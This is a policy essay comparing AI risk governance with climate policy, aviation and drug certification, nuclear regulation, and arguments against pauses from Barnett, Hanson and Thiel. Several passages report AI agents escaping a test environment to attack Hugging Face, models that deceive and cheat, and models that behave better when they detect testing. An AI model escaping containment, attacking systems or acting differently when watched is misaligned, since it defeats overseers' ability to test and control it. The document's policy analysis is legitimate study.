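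*AI Risk Skepticism* argues that climate denial dangerously delayed government action and that denial of AI risk could have a similar effect. But climate deniers were mostly disputing a consensus of researchers, while the paper itself cites a 2009 panel of AI experts who were sceptical of the more radical fears about losing control of computers. Many researchers have become more worried since then, but others, such as Yann LeCun, have not, so it would be misleading to equate every doubter of AI risk with a climate denier.

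### Climate change instead of the bomb

Some writers compare AI to climate change rather than nuclear weapons because they expect the harm to come gradually and from many people. Kembery organises most of his dissertation around the bomb but argues against the metaphor in his conclusion. The bomb came from a single, centralised and vastly expensive national project, and a country either had one or did not. He expects dangerous AI to spread through small models, published weights and training on scattered machines. In that case, he argues, AI would be more like climate change, with many people pursuing their own interests and the risks slowly adding up until they cause sudden shifts that call for a global response. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also contrasts the bomb with AI, which tens of firms are developing across many countries.

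Kembery proposes speeding up where people can reverse their actions, and slowing down or even pausing where they may not be able to. A company could offer free access to a powerful model on its own servers, since it can always withdraw the service. It should be much more careful about publishing the weights, or techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. He would have researchers measure how much each kind of access helps malicious users and how much it helps everyone else. If nobody could manage the risks of a line of research, he would consider moving its funding elsewhere. The MIRI treaty, drafted with the same worry about cheaper training, would instead restrict research into efficiency.

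Others who cite climate change want AI institutions modelled on those created to address it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, interviewed in The Guardian's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* in October 2023, suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses published studies rather than doing its own research, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The International AI Safety Report has since taken on part of that role for AI.

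*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a related environmental example, the protection of the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The paper attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement about the risk, the availability of substitutes, and financial help that made the treaty attractive to developing countries. It suggests that countries could cooperate on AI safety research in a similar way, but warns that AI develops faster and that competition over it is more immediate.

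### Measured physics and unwanted by-products

Comparing AI with climate change can make the danger of AI sound better established than it is. Afina and Lewis (2023) complain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that talk of an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons and climate change is distorting the debate about regulation. Greenhouse warming rests on physics that anyone can check. John Tyndall showed around 1860 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and instruments on a Hawaiian volcano have recorded its rising concentration in the air since 1958. No comparable series of measurements links capable AI models to human extinction.

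In *Our house is on fire*, Bhattacharya and Bera call the 10 to 25 percent odds of an AI catastrophe "unscientific in their mathematical basis". In a September 2026 article carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, the journalist Chico Harlan notes that even the boldest predictions of extinction often leave out how it would happen. He quotes Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who objects that climate change is not a hypothetical threat because it is already killing people.

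Advocates can reply that a precautionary rule is meant for cases where proof is incomplete. Bhattacharya and Bera themselves think such high odds should be taken seriously. Bill McKibben, who has written about the greenhouse effect for almost forty years, goes further. In *A human environmentalism*, he notes that serious people see a non-trivial chance of human extinction, and he counts this among the good reasons to "pull the plug" on AI, as far as that is still possible.

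That reply is fair, but it leaves open which warnings are credible enough to act on. Without some test, any story that is frightening enough could justify any restriction. Evidence about individual steps towards a catastrophe is more useful for judging a warning than anyone's estimate of the overall odds. Sandberg points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, and to a report on how AI already speeds up the development of more powerful models. Both make some of the steps more believable, but neither shows that people would permanently lose control. Climate scientists also argue about their extreme cases, including the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, but the basic physics does not depend on the outcome.

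Restricting AI also differs from restricting carbon emissions in what people would lose. Carbon dioxide is a byproduct of the electricity and transport people want, and solar panels and electric cars can provide both with far lower emissions. The capability that AI companies sell is also what makes a system dangerous, so limiting the danger may mean limiting the product.

Bengio and colleagues would partly dispute this, because they think research might solve the problem of AI systems having undesirable goals. They want large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. On that view, unintended goals are like carbon dioxide, and safety research is like the search for cleaner energy. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suspects that a lack of political will is now a bigger obstacle to solving both problems than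 a lack of technical solutions. Harlan, however, writes that solutions for AI do not yet exist. Better safety research would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a model that always obeys its user is still dangerous if it can tell a terrorist how to make a pathogen.

### Late and partial action

The climate comparison can also be a reason for pessimism. In February 2025, after the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety at a summit in Paris, Hassabis said "Just look at climate" when he told Axios (2025) that international rules seemed very difficult for the world to achieve.

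Climate policy has achieved something, though. Harlan reports that earlier projections put warming as high as 4 degrees above pre-industrial levels, while present policies and trends point to about 2.6 degrees, still far more than governments have said they could accept. Roberts (2026), in *So, how's the climate doing?*, describes a common view among politically aware people that the outlook is "grim but manageable". He also notes that President Trump has pulled the United States out of the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention.

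Partial success in limiting climate change is worthwhile because each tenth of a degree of warming avoided helps somebody. Partial success may be worth much less with AI if it has a point of no return. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that the case for cooperation grows stronger over time in climate policy but not in AI. At first each country gains by leaving emissions cuts to others, but the damage eventually becomes so visible that cooperation is plainly worth it. With artificial general intelligence, visible damage may come too late to change anyone's mind, and the reward for refusing to cooperate is unlike anything countries have faced before.

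The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, because they were public and came before any catastrophe. AI has displaced climate change on some agendas. Before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, Harlan expected them to discuss AI safety but probably not global warming, which Trump calls a hoax.

If governments are likely to act late, they could decide on their response in advance. Bengio and colleagues want rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until such rules exist, companies would make "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures they will take if tests reveal a particular dangerous ability. Steffen is more interested in adaptation. He thinks experience with climate change could help people prepare for the disruption AI may bring, which they would need to do even if nobody managed to slow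 AI down.

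## The case for testing before release drawn from aircraft, medicines and reactors

A manufacturer may design any airliner or medicine, but it may not sell one until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe. The middle position in the AI debate would extend this rule to frontier systems, so that developers could keep building them but someone independent would decide which ones they may release. People can support this without agreeing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, as long as they think a company is a poor judge of the dangers of a product it wants to sell.

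Dario Amodei of Anthropic developed this case in three essays in 2026. He changed both the fields he drew on and the policy he favored as his worries changed.

| Essay | Main comparison | What outsiders would examine | What a regulator could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Aircraft, cars and medicines | The finished model | Its release |
| September | Banks | The company's daily work, including training | Not specified; companies and governments would agree limits |
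| November | Banks, with rules as binding as those for aircraft and medicines | The model and the company, from the start of training | Training, internal use and release |

### From aircraft to banks to speed limits

Before June, Amodei asked mainly for transparency. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers disclose more about their safety work. Amodei feared that stricter laws would miss the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that the risks are now clear. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he thinks could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

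AI now seemed to Amodei most like cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. An outside tester would examine every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on these grounds. It could do the testing itself or authorise private testers and inspect them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework also calls for investment in society's defences, for instance against biological threats.

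The June essay also contains two nuclear comparisons. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and that governments might then need harsher rules, though he leaves this open. In foreign policy he already treats AI as something like nuclear weapons, and he wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. The comparison with aircraft safety would not justify that policy, since countries sell airliners to their rivals.

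He also wants to change the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one of the regulators he uses as a model. He expects AI to produce many more medicines, and he would have the FDA accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, to shorten a process that typically takes seven to eight years. These positions are consistent if AI makes medicines more predictable while becoming less predictable itself. But they mean he is borrowing the principle of approval before sale, not the speed at which regulators apply it.

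By September, Amodei wanted more than inspection before release. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so inspecting only finished products would have been too late to prevent it.

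Banking offered a better precedent, because a bank can get into trouble at any time and regulators sometimes place supervisors inside it. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would look at how a company trains its models as well as at the results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

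The same essay introduced pacing. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would give outside evaluators a second job, verifying that a company had slowed down, because its rivals would want proof.

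Bank supervision has a mixed record, however. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced its managers to fix them in time. Evaluators at an AI company would need someone with the power to act on their reports.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account in Diario TI, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could block either step, as well as a release. Self-improvement would be subject to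 a 60-to-90-day wait, during which developers could still use a new model for safety work. An agency could also stop models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers these capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no values for them. The MIRI treaty's limit on computation is cruder but easier to apply, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is at least partly trained, so an inspector enforcing a capability threshold would have to rely on a forecast or interrupt the run.

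He still compares AI with aviation and medicines to argue that compliance should be compulsory. Those fields control some activity before sale. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, and a drug company needs the FDA's permission to give a new compound to its first volunteer. Medicine also has something like Amodei's waiting period. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within a couple of hours of one another. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators now expect researchers to treat one volunteer and watch for a reaction before treating the next.

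But neither regulator limits how fast an industry's technology may improve. The June essay's comparison with nuclear materials is a closer match for such a limit, since governments restrict who may produce and hold plutonium even if nobody intends to sell it. Amodei has not said that AI already needs restrictions like these, but his November law would apply to work still in the laboratory.

Anthropic's first steps, the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait, are much smaller. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work and has held back general releases until it can detect misuse better. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In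 *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the lower speed should have been 85. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

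### How makers prove that something is safe

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer must obtain a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on which rules apply, engineers analyse how each system could fail, and test pilots fly prototypes. Under FAA guidance, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

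European guidance explains where this number comes from. In the past, serious accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set one system-caused accident in ten million hours as the most they would accept in a new design. They assumed an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them.

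Engineers estimate how often an aircraft will fail by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the results, because testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours, provided nothing can disable both at once. The method doesn't work for software, which fails because somebody made a mistake rather than because a part wore out. Regulators therefore ask for stricter methods of writing and checking code when an error would be more dangerous, instead of setting a failure rate for software errors.

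Medicines regulators learn about a drug from trials that expose more and more people to it. According to the FDA, the first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third 300 to 3,000. About a third of drugs in the second phase go on to the third. The agency weighs each drug's benefits against its risks instead of applying one maximum death rate to every drug, so it may accept a dangerous cancer drug but reject a much safer headache pill.

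Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that the reaction affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. If ten million patients took the drug, thousands could still have the reaction. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval and can ask a company to withdraw the product. An AI company can likewise watch how people use a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

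For reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one accident that damages the core in every 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). It uses this goal to judge its rules and proposed changes to plants, but does not require plants to meet it to get a licence. To estimate the risk, analysts start with events such as a burst pipe and calculate the chance that every safety system meant to stop the accident would fail. The actual record is worse than the goal, since the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were outside the Commission's authority, but the gap is a reason not to trust a calculated number too much.

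### A one percent risk of mass death

Other industries are allowed to run more than a one percent risk of some disasters, although campaigners for a pause often say that none could run even a one percent risk of mass death. The United States has about 95 power reactors. If each had the core-damage frequency that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats as its limit, the chance of at least one core melting within forty years would be about 30 percent. Regulators accept this because a core can melt without killing anyone outside the plant, as happened at Three Mile Island. Airlines and carmakers also stay in business although some of their customers will certainly die.

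The claim is much stronger if mass death means a large share of humanity. Regulators require worse outcomes to be less likely. Aviation regulators allow a failure that might kill a few people no more than about once in ten million flight hours, and one that would destroy the aircraft must be a hundred times rarer. An event that killed eight billion people would be about forty million times as deadly as the crash of an airliner carrying 200. No regulator has licensed a product that its own experts thought had a one percent chance of killing that many people.

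Governments have treated industries that grew up without such a licence differently. Outdoor air pollution, much of it from burning fuel, kills millions of people every year, and some people who study climate change think the chance of a global catastrophe is at least one percent. Governments have tried to cut emissions but have not ordered all industry to stop at once. The campaigners' claim is therefore a good argument for bringing AI under a licensing system, where a one percent risk would be unacceptable, but it is weaker as a description of what societies tolerate.

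### When nobody has measured the danger

Sceptics object that industrial safety standards rest on measured averages, whereas a one percent chance of AI catastrophe is a personal guess. Multiplying that guess by eight billion lives produces a frightening number but doesn't make the guess more reliable. They add that a regulator who accepted this reasoning could forbid almost anything.

Advocates reply that missing measurements are a reason to withhold approval. A drug company cannot ask the FDA to assume that its product has no side effects because nobody has studied them. The applicant has to supply the evidence, so advocates do not need to show that one percent is the right figure. This accurately describes how approval works, but withholding approval can also cause harm, such as when patients die waiting for a good drug.

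Regulators have also measured less than the objection implies. American authorities licensed dozens of reactors before 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study gave the first full estimate of how often a core might melt. Until then, they relied on strong containment buildings, backup cooling and wide safety margins. Aviation authorities still approve flight software without requiring an estimate of its failure rate. An AI regulator could similarly require several independent safeguards and check how a company trains and monitors its models.

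Those regulators had broad agreement about how things could go wrong. Nuclear engineers knew that fuel melts if it loses its cooling, and drug companies know what kind of trial the FDA expects. AI researchers, by contrast, have no agreed test that would show a highly capable model will stay under control, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Requiring proof of control before release may therefore amount to a ban, which supporters of the middle position say they do not want. Testing is more promising for misuse, because an evaluator can try to get help with a cyberattack or a pathogen and record how often the safeguards fail.

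### The Boeing 737 Max

Certification can also fail when the measurements are good. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, and within a year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, had ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 rather than take longer to design a replacement. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input.

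MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor. FAA practice would not have allowed this if Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, but Boeing rated it lower because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, though most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to ordinary low-speed flight. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had hidden the extension from the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. More training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

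A faulty reading set off the software on a Lion Air 737 Max in October 2018, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Soon afterwards, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for twenty months.

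Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* treats the 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, and says that pressure is even greater in AI. The FAA did regulate the plane, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the design. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ many of the people best able to test their models.

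The FAA also certified the Max as a modification of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so its review concentrated on the changes. AI companies release new versions every few months. A regulator would fall behind if it examined each one from the beginning, but if it examined only the changes, it might miss how a new ability interacted with an old safeguard. The aviation industry was able to correct its mistake after crashes of the Max had killed 346 people. If AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, nobody would be able to correct a similar mistake.

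### Companies that write their own rules

Critics of Amodei accept many of his ideas but do not want him to be the one to carry them out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company are in a weaker position. If they earn a fraction of what the company's staff do, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company's success. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001.

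The first results are mixed. The evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR concluded capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could not have found this out themselves, and it supports Amodei's case for slowing down. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi praises the company for letting evaluators in but says that AI developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

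Anthropic's lobbying has attracted more anger than its evaluators have. In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act. AI companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

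Anthropic's draft AI safety bill reverses the burden of proof used in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA before it can sell anything, and the FAA can refuse a certificate without showing that a crash is imminent. Under the draft bill, a company could release its model unless the government proved the danger in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House of Representatives, and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic promised changes after the backlash, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

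Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER in important ways, in comments that thezvi collects in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He can see why someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers, since a president could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An independent safety evaluator would need protection from the White House as well as from the companies.

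Amodei's November proposals answer several of these complaints. He now says that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". As Tech Trenches notes, his speed limit has no bill or sponsor yet, and outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is keeping its 14-day rule. The blog also suggests that regulation would favor the companies already at the frontier. Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, can easily afford evaluators and a three-month wait. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would lose that exemption just as it began to catch up.

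## The case for speed drawn from over-cautious regulation and false alarms

A rule that keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe also keeps it from the people it would have helped. Some advocates of fast AI development start from this loss and argue that fear of rare disasters has already stopped or delayed life-saving technologies, above all nuclear power and new medicines, and that AI is next. Estimates of the lives lost vary widely, but the argument requires only that the losses exceed the harm that caution prevented.

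Many of the same people add that predictions of catastrophe have a terrible record. This is a separate argument from the one about over-cautious regulation, because regulators can be too slow to approve a technology even when its dangers are real, and an alarm can be false even if no regulator acts on it.

### Why rules tighten and seldom loosen

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by holding back something useful, and the public blames it almost entirely for the first error. If a new drug injures people, doctors can trace the injuries to it, newspapers can name the victims, and Congress can summon the official who approved it. If a good drug arrives two years late, patients it would have saved die of their disease, and their families rarely know that a treatment was awaiting approval.

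Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused for more than a year to approve thalidomide, a sedative that harmed thousands of unborn children in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962, and two months later Congress tightened the law on medicines. Kelsey was right, but officials get no such recognition for approving a good drug a year early. An ambitious reviewer who has doubts will therefore ask for another study.

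Rules pile up for the same reason. Legislators add a rule after an accident. If ten years pass without another, its supporters credit the rule, and anyone who repeals it risks being blamed for the next accident. Companies that have already paid to comply may also defend the rule because it keeps new competitors out.

Regulators' tendency towards over-caution has exceptions. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and later that month the agency issued rules to speed up treatments for life-threatening illnesses. Those patients knew how delay was harming them. Regulators can also err towards leniency, as the FAA did when it let the 737 Max keep flying after the first crash.

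For AI, this suggests that the bias towards caution is likely to be weaker for models already in use, since millions of customers would complain if a popular one disappeared. It is likely to be stronger for future models, because people wouldn't notice the absence of a cure that such a model could have helped to find.

### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Critics of nuclear regulation often cite a rule on radiation exposure. American power plants may expose a member of the public to no more than 1 millisievert a year, about a third of what the average American receives from natural sources. Even below that limit, operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard known as ALARA.

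ALARA is based on the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Operators must therefore keep reducing exposure for as long as further reductions are "reasonably" achievable. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argues that this ties the cost of safety to whatever the industry can afford. If a new reactor design produced electricity for a fifth less than coal, for example, its owner could afford more shielding. The extra shielding would then seem reasonable, and paying for it would use up the saving.

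This account tends to leave out a limit on costs in the actual rules. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that plants need not add equipment to reduce their releases if it cost more than $1,000 for each person-rem avoided, which is 10 millisieverts to one person or the same total spread over several. By 2022 the Commission's general figure for the value of avoiding a person-rem was $5,200, but inflation accounts for most of the increase, so this part of the system has tightened rather little in half a century. The principle is also open to challenge, since President Trump ordered the Commission in May 2025 to reconsider it.

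An AI law could repeat the mistake Devanney describes if it told developers to make their models as safe as they reasonably could, because the richest companies could always afford another round of tests. A law could avoid this by stating in advance how much evidence is enough, though regulators would first have to agree on what to measure.

### Andreessen and Thierer on permission

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the most heated version of the case for speed in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). His examples included deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he spoiled a powerful argument with a list of enemies that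 included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

The list also included the precautionary principle. Andreessen claims that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. More fundamentally, the charge of murder doesn't remove the need to compare deaths from delay with deaths from haste. If a government is responsible for every death that a delayed model would have prevented, a company is equally responsible for every death that a hasty release causes.

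*The techno-optimist's fallacy*, an essay on the blog Slow Boring, agrees that activists in the 1970s made nuclear power regulation so burdensome that plants were no longer profitable. But it points out that fission can be pretty dangerous, and it objects to generalizing from one badly regulated technology to all technologies.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they would do serious harm. He thinks that if governments plan around the worst outcomes, the best ones will never happen. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, through lawsuits, recalls and existing consumer law, and he cites the American internet of the 1990s as proof that this approach works.

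In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Thierer's remedies suit harms that a company can pay for afterwards, but they are much less useful for a harm that would destroy the company, the court and the plaintiff.

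### Barnett and Hanson on pauses that do not end

Opponents of a pause also fear that nobody would lift it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance at between 10 and 50 percent that society would hold back advanced AI by more than ten years, through restrictions with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen:

- Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done for human cloning.
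- They could extend a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany announced a nuclear moratorium of three months, which became part of a complete phase-out.
- They could allow a technology in principle but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone builds it. American nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

Barnett thinks an AI pause would be unusually hard to end. If governments wait for proof of safety, they may wait for decades, because a system might hide its intentions from inspectors. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so capabilities might jump once it ended and developers could use all that computing power at once. That risk would be a reason to keep extending the pause.

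Barnett's German example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had already decided to leave nuclear power under an earlier government, and Angela Merkel had postponed the closures only in the autumn of 2010. The moratorium returned the country to a policy the public had supported for years. He also lists the 1958 halt to nuclear tests as a temporary measure that became a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty. He does acknowledge pauses that governments or scientists lifted, including those on recombinant DNA and on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. And Anthropic's forced suspension of its best models in June 2026 ended within three weeks.

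Barnett's other objection concerns enforcement. He cites an estimate that training a human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and says that much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban raised the cost of hardware elevenfold, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Any country that defected might become enormously rich. He compares the problem with tax havens, which governments have failed to abolish even though havens gain far less. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. If he is right, a pause without such a state would fail by itself, so his fear of a permanent halt applies mainly to a world that already had a global police state.

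Jeffrey Heninger, who studied the restraint on nuclear power and geoengineering, disagrees that restraining a technology requires a police state. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* he notes that ordinary institutions were enough in those cases. Innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international norms tend to lack some of these. He thinks governments can prevent an invention far more easily than stop its spread. His argument would be much weaker once advanced AI existed and others only had to copy it.

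The economist Robin Hanson reaches the same conclusion as Barnett from a longer stretch of history. In *This time is always different* he writes that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented in some way, and that "doomers" often managed to block one in a large region for a time, which on average went badly for those regions. He concedes that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than the rest. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, who will differ from their makers and win conflicts with them, as children eventually do. He also favors insurance against job losses and legal liability to discourage the worst outcomes.

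Hanson doesn't list the blocked changes, so the average is hard to check. A region that rejected a good technology could see what it had lost and usually recover by copying its neighbours, but a fatal technology adopted everywhere would leave no neighbours to copy. He also says that no committee has ever had the power to wait until a change seemed good and then allow it, and that committees typically just block change. That may be true of committees with worldwide authority, but national medicines regulators approve new drugs every month, and the American biohazard committee let recombinant DNA research resume.

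### Thiel on fear and world government

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks people fear the wrong disaster. He uses the example of the Antichrist, a deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world before its end. In older novels, the Antichrist wins through mysterious speeches. In an October 2024 interview, published as the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, Thiel suggests a leader could more plausibly take over by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", because people have known since 1945 that weapons could destroy civilisation.

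The usual remedy for dangers that cross borders is global government, and Thiel notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called for something like it. Thiel says that to stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Such a government would have no rival to check it and nobody could escape it. He also expects an economy that stops growing to turn nasty, because each person can gain only at someone else's expense, and he thinks this too leads to dictatorship. In a passage quoted by the magazine Arc, he says that existential risk "pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it".

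Thiel grants that the technologies are dangerous but thinks it is even more dangerous not to build them. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a premise the argument needs, which is that AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future. If biotechnology or cheap energy could also drive growth, limiting frontier AI would not necessarily cause stagnation.

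Nuclear history gives Thiel less support than he claims. In 1946 an American film offered viewers a choice of "one world or none", but frightened governments armed against one another and later negotiated limits instead of forming a world state. The IAEA has inspected civilian nuclear sites since the 1960s, but it does not govern any country. Thiel also tells the Hoover Institution that people should worry far more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody is worried about the Antichrist. Neglect is a reason to examine a danger more closely, but it does not make the danger more likely.

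Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) recounts that Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That the argument is convenient for Thiel doesn't make it wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular AI rule is well designed.

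### Their positions in 2026

The incidents of 2026 led several heads of AI companies to support pacing, but they did not change these critics' position. Thiel gave new lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October. In *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Tuddenham (2026) reports that Thiel accused both men of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity, and that his hard line now separates him from Amodei, Altman and Musk.

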